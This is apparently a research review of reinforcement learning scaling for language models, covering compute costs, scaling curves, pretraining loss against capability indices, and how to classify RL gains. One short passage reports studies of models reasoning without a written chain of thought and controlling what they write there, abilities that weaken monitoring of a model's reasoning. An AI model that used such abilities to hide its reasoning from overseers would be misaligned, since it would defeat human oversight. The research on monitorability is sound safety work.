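In an invented example, a company has spent $1 million on reinforcement learning and expects to spend $1 billion running the model. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold would cost another $9 million. If the model then needed only a third of the tokens for the same quality, the company would save about $670 million. But if the company had already spent $100 million on reinforcement learning, the next tenfold increase would cost $900 million, which is more than it would save.

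Ord estimated that by November 2025 developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by nearly as much. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and Ord compared such an increase to replacing each GPU with five data centres the size of the original. He expected one or two more tenfold increases before further growth became expensive.

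### Disputes over the estimate

Denain agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that extra inference often takes less compute than further reinforcement learning to improve on a task the model can already do. He thinks the gap may be even wider than Ord suggests, because Ord mostly ignores repeated attempts and other ways of using inference compute. But Denain gives the 10,000× figure little weight. OpenAI's original charts had no numbers on their compute axes, and Ord estimated his slopes from a small number of points. A later version of the charts marks relative compute and confirms the factor of 100, but it has no additional points and covers only competition mathematics.

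Denain also argues that better methods change the slope. He cites experiments in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with much less compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's line for reinforcement learning were twice as steep, 100 times as much training would be worth about as much as 100 times as much inference. Denain adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, and that much of the work since then has gone into new subjects. Ord answers that other leading developers' models are about as good as OpenAI's, so none of these companies is likely to be scaling much better. That is weak evidence about slopes, since companies can reach similar results with different amounts of compute.

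The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that comparing slopes misses the main purpose of the training. Extra thinking eventually stops helping, and he argued that reinforcement learning raises the level at which this happens. He asked whether Grok 4 without its reinforcement learning could match the finished model if it thought for 100 times as long. Ord agreed that training makes longer reasoning productive, but replied that users still have to pay for the reasoning. Denain agrees with Kokotajlo on the facts, noting that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. For those tasks, the gain from reinforcement learning cannot be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference compute.

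A mathematical objection concerns the explanation for the poor scaling. Ord had linked it to the small amount of information in each reward. But suppose pretraining gives a score of a + b × log₁₀(C) for compute C, and reinforcement learning always needs 10,000 times as much compute for the same result. Its score is then:

- a + b × log₁₀(C / 10,000) = a − 4b + b × log₁₀(C)

The curve moves down by 4b, but its slope is still b. A flatter slope requires an inefficiency that grows during training.

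Ord accepted that his explanation was incomplete and suggested that longer rollouts could account for the rest. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over about 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps would then have half the slope when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

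Overfitting could also flatten the curve. While reinforcement learning was cheap, developers could add compute more easily than they could build new tasks, so models may have trained too long on too few tasks. If so, adding tasks would make the curve somewhat steeper. The critic who raised the mathematical objection guessed that a 100× increase in pretraining has the same effect as a 1,000× to 10,000× increase in reinforcement learning, well below Ord's estimate of 1,000,000×.

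### A curve with a ceiling

The improved recipe that Denain cites comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 processors to study how results depend on compute and on the method. For a fixed model and set of training problems, they fitted this curve:

- R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

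R is the average success rate on problems held out from training, and C is the compute used so far. R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the *ceiling*, the rate the curve approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example, R₀ is 0.20, A is 0.60, C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The success rate is 0.24 after 100 GPU-hours, 0.40 after 1,000, 0.56 after 10,000 and just under 0.60 after 100,000. The curve is nearly straight around its midpoint when compute is on a logarithmic axis, but the last tenfold increase adds only 0.03.

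Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In the largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the results up to 100,000. The actual results were close to the prediction. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, and predicted its results at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000.

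Some changes to the method moved the ceiling, while others mainly affected how quickly the model approached it:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A different update formula, CISPO or GSPO, instead of a variant of GRPO | Much higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Longer rollouts, from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
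| Larger batches | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Less waiting between generation and updates | Faster, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of averaging losses and scaling advantages | Mainly speed |

The update formula matters because GRPO's clipping can stop the model from learning from a token whose probability has already changed too much. CISPO limits the weight of such a token but still lets the model learn from it. Numerical precision matters because the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the update.

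These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues started from their best combination and reversed one choice at a time, most versions of the 8-billion-parameter model reached a similar ceiling. Even reverting to the GRPO variant mainly slowed training. But the more precise arithmetic still helped the larger model.

A method that leads early can therefore fall behind later, so a developer who compares methods only in short runs may choose the wrong one. The results on rollout length also fit Ord's view that reinforcement learning and longer thinking go together, since allowing longer rollouts raised the level of performance that training could reach.

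The S-shape is another problem for the 10,000× estimate. Ord says the straight lines in OpenAI's charts are presumably the middle of a larger S-curve. If so, a run with the same model and problems could reach its ceiling before using 10,000 times as much compute. A larger model can raise the ceiling. In these experiments, Llama 4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

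### Dividing a budget of rollouts

A developer with a fixed budget must also decide how to divide it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues, in the *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure the budget in rollouts and split it into three parts:

- total rollouts = rollouts per problem × problems per step × number of steps

For example, with 120 problems per step, 960,000 rollouts are enough for either 1,000 steps with 8 rollouts per problem or 125 steps with 64 rollouts per problem. The model gets fewer updates in the second case, but each update draws on more attempts at each problem.

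Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. The number of problems per step made little difference within a moderate range. If hardware limits batch size, they recommend many problems with few rollouts each for a small budget, and fewer problems with more rollouts each for a large one.

On easy problems, which the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, more rollouts mostly improved the worst result among several attempts, making the model more dependable. The benefit on hard problems, which the starting model solved at most about 6% of the time, came from finding rare successes. The useful number of rollouts levelled off sooner on hard problems, because the model also needed many successive updates to make progress. It also levelled off sooner with small sets of problems, because the model began to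 overfit.

Khatri and colleagues saw almost no difference between 8 and 32 rollouts per problem when they kept the total batch size the same. They used moderate-sized batches and thought larger ones might show clearer differences. The best way to split a batch between problems and rollouts per problem also varies with the starting model and the difficulty of the problems, so a developer can't simply copy the numbers from either study.

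### Scaling laws from 2026

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the S-shaped curve against a straight line on a logarithmic axis. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the S-shaped curve were often almost indistinguishable. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off, and the S-shaped curve predicted its average score better. Both formulas were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

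Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both formulas fit. In their simplified model, a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning makes the successful strategies more likely. Over a limited range, either formula closely approximates the resulting improvement, so a developer can't tell from a good fit whether a ceiling is near.

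Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. But neither Khatri and colleagues nor Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested a prediction beyond about three times the compute used to fit it. Ord's comparison extends OpenAI's o1 chart from a 100-fold range of compute to a 10,000-fold range, and the o3 chart is the only direct evidence over the wider range.

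A law for reinforcement learning also needs to account for pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models of ten sizes, pretrained with budgets from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 operations and fine-tuned on puzzles before reinforcement learning. At a given size, the models with more pretraining scored higher after fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning started from a better model.

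### The share of training compute

The developers of most leading models keep the amount of reinforcement learning secret. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

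A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Without newer figures from these companies, reinforcement learning's current share of training compute is uncertain.

Any such share also depends on whether compute is counted in GPU-hours or in operations. The 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero appears to be a ratio of GPU-hours. In operations, with rollouts of 8,000 tokens, the share is only about 0.4%, because generating text leaves much of a GPU's capacity for arithmetic unused. For Olmo 3 32B Think, the share was 9% in GPU-hours (including preference tuning) and less than 0.5% in operations. The longer run that produced Olmo 3.1 Think added about 113,000 GPU-hours and raised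 the GPU-hour share to about 20%.

Ord's calculation depends on the ratio of reinforcement learning's cost to pretraining's, and GPU-hours are a better guide to that ratio than operation counts. Reinforcement learning probably does much less arithmetic per GPU-hour, so if a developer reports equal numbers of operations for the two, reinforcement learning may already cost several times as much as pretraining. It is unclear from the public evidence whether the comparison for Grok 4 is in operations or GPU-hours.

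### Reasoning without written steps

A model can also do some reasoning inside the calculation that produces each token, without writing it down. Researchers test this by making a model answer immediately. If reinforcement learning mainly made each token's calculation more powerful, it should improve these immediate answers too.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a base model's perplexity falls, and with some changes to the model's architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can instead increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. They studied both abilities because each can make it harder for people to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

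draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity are better at answering without written reasoning. Denain reports a similar impression about training: more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to make a model do more steps of reasoning within a single token. This supports Ord's view that the extra steps come mostly from longer outputs. It leaves room for some gain at equal length, since reinforcement learning can still teach a model to choose better steps and waste fewer tokens.

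The result also makes it harder to compare generations of models. Denain notes that reasoning within a single token has been improving quickly, so tasks that once needed a long chain of thought may come to need a much shorter one. If a new model needs a third of the tokens, a chart of score against tokens will look the same whether the reduction came from better pretraining or more reinforcement learning. This is less of a concern for o3 and GPT-5, because OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little over that period.

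## Models with the same pretraining loss and different abilities

Comparing a commercial model's pretraining loss with its benchmark scores gives a rough idea of where its abilities came from. The loss measures how good the base model was, and the scores measure how good the finished product is. If two models have the same loss but very different scores, most of the difference probably arose after pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic published enough figures in late 2026 for outsiders to make this comparison.

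### How a capability index works

No single benchmark can track several years of progress. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, and different models often take different tests. A *capability index* is a single score for a model, fitted statistically to its results on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a formula of this kind:

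- expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Researchers fit C, D and α for all models and benchmarks at once, so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This lets them compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models were run on the benchmarks used for both.

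In an invented example, two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 160, and α is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 130 scores 50% on the first and 5% on the second. A model with a capability of 150 scores 88% and 27%.

Adding 10 to every C and every D would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 149 is not 17% more capable than one at 127.

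### Equal losses, unequal scores

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses and index scores in December 2026, in reply to Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a limit on AI development. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (机器之心 and Faisal, 2026) reports the figures used in the table. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, so the last column gives scores and uncertainty ranges from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* as a check.

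| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

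Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so 0.279 does not mean that Claude's base models are better than OpenAI's.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. The models rank in the same order on both indices, and on Epoch AI's version the ranges for GPT-4o and o1 don't overlap. Faisal quotes Kaplan's interpretation that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its capability but not an upper bound.

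The 22-point gap reflects both better training and more inference-time compute for each answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists o1 and o3 at their "high" setting and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, while GPT-4o answers without a long chain of thought. Ord's comparison of two Claude models suggests that the extra inference-time compute may contribute more than the better training on mathematics.

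Claude 3.6 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, but the table shows it gaining 2.9 points over its predecessor on Anthropic's index at the same loss. This suggests that ordinary improvements in post-training raised scores on their own, although Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.6 Sonnet is wide enough to include no gain. The next step, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, added 7.6 points.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is also missing a case:

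| | Not a reasoning model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o3: 149 |
| Loss of 0.876 | GPT-4.5: 137 | no score published |

The table shows that o3's post-training and thinking time outweighed GPT-4.5's better pretraining. Better pretraining may still have helped, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, though some of that gain may be due to newer post-training. A reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 might have scored well above 149.

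Equal loss does not guarantee that two base models are equal. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and two models could predict that code equally well even if one had seen far more worked mathematics during midtraining. That model would respond better to reinforcement learning, and the benefit of that midtraining would look like a gain from post-training.

### OpenAI's flat years

The figures in the table below come from overfeed.news and 机器之心. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

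| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. It stayed nearly flat until GPT-5.2 and, according to Mowshowitz, began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

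GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, at the end of the flat period, and was still much better than the model it replaced. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, rose from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 52.9% for GPT-5.2, and the score on FrontierMath's first three tiers rose from 31.0% to 40.3%. OpenAI ran each model at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5.2 had a new, higher setting, so some of the improvement may come from longer thinking. But OpenAI also reports that with reasoning switched off in both models, GPT-5.2 was substantially better at using tools, which longer thinking can't explain.

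The cost of a given result also fell. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, scored 90.5% at roughly 1/390 of the cost of a preview of o3, which had scored 87% a year earlier. Loss changed little, so this large fall in cost shows how much a developer can improve a product without a base model that predicts text better.

Despite the flat series, Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining never plateaued and was merely receiving less attention. GPT-4.5 supports this view, because it shows that OpenAI could reach a clearly lower loss by early 2025. OpenAI then released o3 with a loss close to GPT-4o's. A company may reasonably prefer a base model that is cheaper to run, especially when it expects the model to write thousands of tokens before each answer. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, to distinguish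 a deliberate choice of smaller models from a real slowdown.

Pachocki still gives pretraining most of the credit and sees later methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from it. The years when pretraining loss was nearly flat are compatible with this view, since a developer can learn to make much better use of a base model of constant quality. But they are harder to reconcile with using loss as the main measure of progress. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI got much better at harnessing its base model while the loss hardly changed.

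### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, leaving out the unreleased one. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year. The second begins in February 2026 and falls by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as steep. At the earlier rate, going from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken more than six years.

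Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio at four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. A single line for 2022 to 2025 also hides the early drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The change in 2026 is even larger when measured against the flat years alone.

Because of diminishing returns, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.80 normally takes more effective compute than lowering it from 1.00 to 0.90. So if OpenAI's loss fell seven times faster from a lower starting point, its effective compute for pretraining probably grew more than seven times faster.

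According to Techkoll, METR finds no matching break in either Epoch AI's capability index or its own, although one would expect such a large change to appear there. In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays flat, and both indices let models use tokens freely. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly through either lower loss or better token use before 2026, and more through the other since.

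In an invented example, an index rises by 12 points a year both before and after 2026, although the sources of the gain change. Before 2026, lower loss contributes 1 point a year and better use of tokens contributes 11. From 2026 on, loss falls seven times as fast and contributes 7 points a year, while better use of tokens contributes 5.

The explanation holds only if gains from token use slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up. That could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from reinforcement learning to pretraining. Index points also may not rise linearly as loss falls, which would leave less to explain. METR presents the note as a hypothesis that has had less review than its reports.

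gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the main cause of the faster fall is simpler. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model nicknamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements together and then use a stock of computing power that its earlier models had left untapped. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are long enough for another very large training run, which outsiders usually estimate at three to four months.

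gw does not claim to know that this is true, but regards it as the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. If it is right, the rate of 0.156 a year is partly a one-time recovery and should slow down once the backlog is gone. The unreleased model's loss of 0.732 suggests that this had not yet happened by November 2026.

Techkoll reports METR's view that OpenAI's flat period may account for some of the contrast, and that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic had no comparable flat period, so its losses are a partial test of this explanation. Its speed-up looks modest in the values 机器之心 lists. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, or about 0.027 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225 for Anthropic's best unreleased model, or about 0.043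 a year. These rates are rough because they use only the first and last model in each period, but the increase is far less than sevenfold.

### Doubts about the measurement

The shape of OpenAI's curve might owe something to the way the company measured it. Mowshowitz reports three such concerns.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and GPT-4o introduced another, o200k. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer cuts code into longer pieces, it raises the loss per token. Suppose, for illustration, that a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 970 under the new one. GPT-4's total loss on the file would be 1,000 × 0.91 = 910, and GPT-4o's would be 970 × 0.904 = 877. The total falls by 3.6%, but the loss per token falls by only 0.7%. There may therefore have been some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o that the flat loss per token doesn't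 show. The tokenizer change can't explain the drop in 2026, which came long after it.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The models are all tested on the same text, which reduces the effect of chance, because a file that is unusually hard for one model is probably hard for the others too. The choice of text is a bigger problem, because all of it comes from OpenAI's own codebase. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as something pretraining teams adjust. Adding more code, or code in a similar style, would reduce the loss on this test set faster than it improved the model at everything else.

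Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible. Anthropic's figures are evidence against a pure artifact, because a different company using different test text also recorded a falling loss in 2026. They provide less support for the size of OpenAI's acceleration. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, so the lower losses coincided with new abilities. The finished model had also been through post-training, so its results don't show how much the lower loss contributed.

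### The earlier speed-up in Epoch AI's index

The capability indices also show a trend break, two years before the one in OpenAI's losses. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time-horizon data showed a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

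The break in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in the data. A fit with two connected lines puts the break where the lines meet, which can be earlier than the first model that caused the change. The scores of leading models rose slowly from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 128.3 for GPT-4o in May 2024, then quickly to 142.3 for o1 that December. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, also raised the best score, to 130 in June 2024. The date of the break is consistent with reasoning models being the main cause but doesn't establish it.

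The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), looked at each company separately. The 2024 break was mainly an acceleration by OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no break in 2024 but had one in late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Many people attribute the later break to coding agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist asks whether the cause might instead be large-scale reinforcement learning, which would have benefited Anthropic later than OpenAI.

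The published losses are inconclusive. Anthropic's fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, so its base models also improved over the period that includes the break. OpenAI's break is easier to interpret because its loss was flat at the time.

### Less training compute and a higher score

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137.2 for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's researchers estimated that it used less training compute. OpenAI has not confirmed the figures. If the estimate is right, OpenAI gained almost 13 points in six months while using less training compute, partly by having the model think for longer when answering.

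In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10×. To make such an estimate, researchers compare the scores of a reasoning model and a similar model that doesn't reason at length, then convert the difference into training compute.

The scores from Epoch AI show how much this depends on the exchange rate. Meta trained the models in each of its Llama families on about the same amount of text, so within a family training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. From 7 to 70 billion parameters, Llama 2 rose from 94.5 to 113.6, or 19.2 points for a tenfold increase in compute. From 8 to 405 billion, Llama 3.1 rose from 115.5 to 127.7, or 7.2 points per tenfold increase. Applying each rate to two pairs of models gives:

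| Pair | Difference in points | Gain at Llama 2's rate | Gain at Llama 3.1's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.5 | 2.5× | 11× |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 14.0 | 5× | 87× |

Ho and Berg's estimate of 10× lies inside this range, but the range is so wide that it includes almost any plausible estimate. Llama 3.1's rate is probably more relevant, since its models are closer in ability to the ones in the table. All of these estimates measure how much training compute the method replaces for a developer, and exclude the extra thinking time and what users pay for the longer answers.

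### Gains by period

Loss fell by 0.08 between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so pretraining contributed a lot to that improvement. Over the next year, neither loss nor scores improved much. From mid-2024 to the end of 2025, the loss of OpenAI's main models, except GPT-4.5, was nearly flat while their scores rose by more than 20 points, so almost all of the gain came from post-training and longer thinking. Anthropic's record is similar from June 2024 to February 2025, when three versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss.

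The year 2026 is different because both measures moved. The table shows Anthropic's models from June onward, with the figures that 机器之心 gives:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
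| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The model with the lowest loss also has the highest score, and the three unreleased models improve steadily on both. But Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, and Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher than the unreleased August model at almost the same loss. Post-training and thinking time therefore still contributed a good deal in 2026, alongside much better base models.

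The table can't show what percentage of the improvement came from each source, because some of the gain depends on the base model and reinforcement learning improving together. Tang and colleagues gave the same training to base models of two sizes and found that reinforcement learning is more productive on a stronger base model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on the same index, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration. The gap between the two companies' models therefore includes an unknown difference in how the models were run.

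## Whether a rollout counts as data or as an algorithm

The scores of OpenAI's models rose sharply between GPT-4o and o3 while pretraining loss hardly changed, so most of that gain came from post-training and longer thinking. Researchers disagree about whether to credit such gains to better data or to better algorithms. The distinction matters for forecasts because new algorithms come from research and other developers can often copy them from a paper, whereas each developer has to build or buy its own training tasks, and their supply depends on how quickly people can write and check them.

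### Three tests

There are at least three reasonable ways to classify an improvement:

- *Origin.* Find out where the information came from. If it came from outside the training process, for instance from people or another model, the improvement counts as data. If the training process generated it, the improvement counts as an algorithm.
- *Removal.* Take away one ingredient, such as the training method or the tasks, and credit it with whatever gain disappears.
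- *Spending.* See what the developer paid for. Money for people who write tasks counts towards data, money for research on training methods towards algorithms, and money for processors towards compute.

The tests often give different results for the same improvement:

| Improvement | Origin | Removal | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program learns Go by playing against itself | Algorithm | Algorithm | Research and compute |
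| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that people wrote | Both | Unclear | Mostly compute |
| The same model's correct rollouts, saved and used for imitation | Both | Data | Mostly compute |
| Reinforcement learning in environments that contractors built | Mostly data | Unclear | Data and compute |
| Pretraining on text that a model rewrote | Mostly data | Algorithm | Compute |
| A small model learns from a stronger model's reasoning | Data | Data | Mostly the stronger model's training |

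### Self-play

The easiest case is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned Go from the rules alone, by playing millions of games against itself. Those games were its training data in the ordinary sense, but the program generated all of them. If DeepMind had lost the games, it could have produced new ones with the same method, and it didn't need to pay Go players to supply games or comment on them. All three tests therefore suggest that the games don't count as data.

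Go is unusual because its rules fit on a page and determine the winner of every game. They provide unlimited positions to practise on and error-free scoring. Most work people want from a language model has no such rules, so somebody has to supply the tasks and a way to score them.

### Mathematics problems that people wrote

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, averaging 122 tokens each. The questions total about 3.2 million tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for pretraining. The model generated nearly all the text used in reinforcement learning, writing thousands of tokens for each attempt.

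People still supplied the questions and correct answers, but the model produced the reasoning, so by the origin test the improvement is part data and part algorithm. If every answer were a whole number from 0 to 999, as on the AIME, the answer key would contain at most 10 bits per question, or about 260,000 bits in total. The grader can use the same key to score any number of rollouts.

The removal test doesn't settle the matter, because there is nothing to reward without questions, and questions with bare answers are much less useful without the training method. The result also depends on what is removed. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with random rewards, removing only the correct answers lowered a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by just 7.7 points, though most Llama and OLMo models depended on those answers much more.

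DeepSeek attributes its success to hard questions, a reliable grader and enough compute. It doesn't mention the training algorithm, which it had invented. Once an algorithm works, developers may take it for granted and notice mainly the inputs they have to keep paying for.

### The same rollouts in a file

Partway through building R1, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each question from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. It kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 examples of reasoning. DeepSeek then added another 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and used the combined set of about 4.3 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning.

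Training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts is close to reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, so it would be odd to classify the two differently. But by the removal test, the saved rollouts are data, because a developer can delete all the reinforcement learning software and still train other models on them. The information has the same origin and takes the same compute to generate in both cases, except that here someone kept the text instead of discarding it after one update.

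Companies that sell environments often don't know whether their customers use them for reinforcement learning or to collect training data. For *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. Reinforcement learning was the main use, but developers also ran models in the environments to collect successful attempts for imitation, including during midtraining. One founder said that developers behind the leaders tended to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get working. The same purchase may therefore count as data at one company and as part of a reinforcement learning method at another.

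### Environments that contractors build

Developers commission much of this work because it takes a lot of routine labour. SemiAnalysis gives the example of copying existing websites so that models can practise using a computer, which developers are slow to do themselves. Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
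| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with an environment company | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning. A $200 task would then account for 8% of the combined cost of the task and the compute, and a $2,000 task would account for 45%. The spending test therefore gives a mixture whose proportions depend on the kind of task.

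Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero cost far less per question. The run cost $202,000 and used questions about 333,000 times in total, or about 61 cents per use. At that price, paying hundreds of dollars for a question would have made little sense. But when a developer spends thousands of dollars on compute for each task, a badly made task can waste more money than it cost to buy.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. If OpenAI also spent $1 billion on environments, that would equal only about 5% of its projected spending on this compute.

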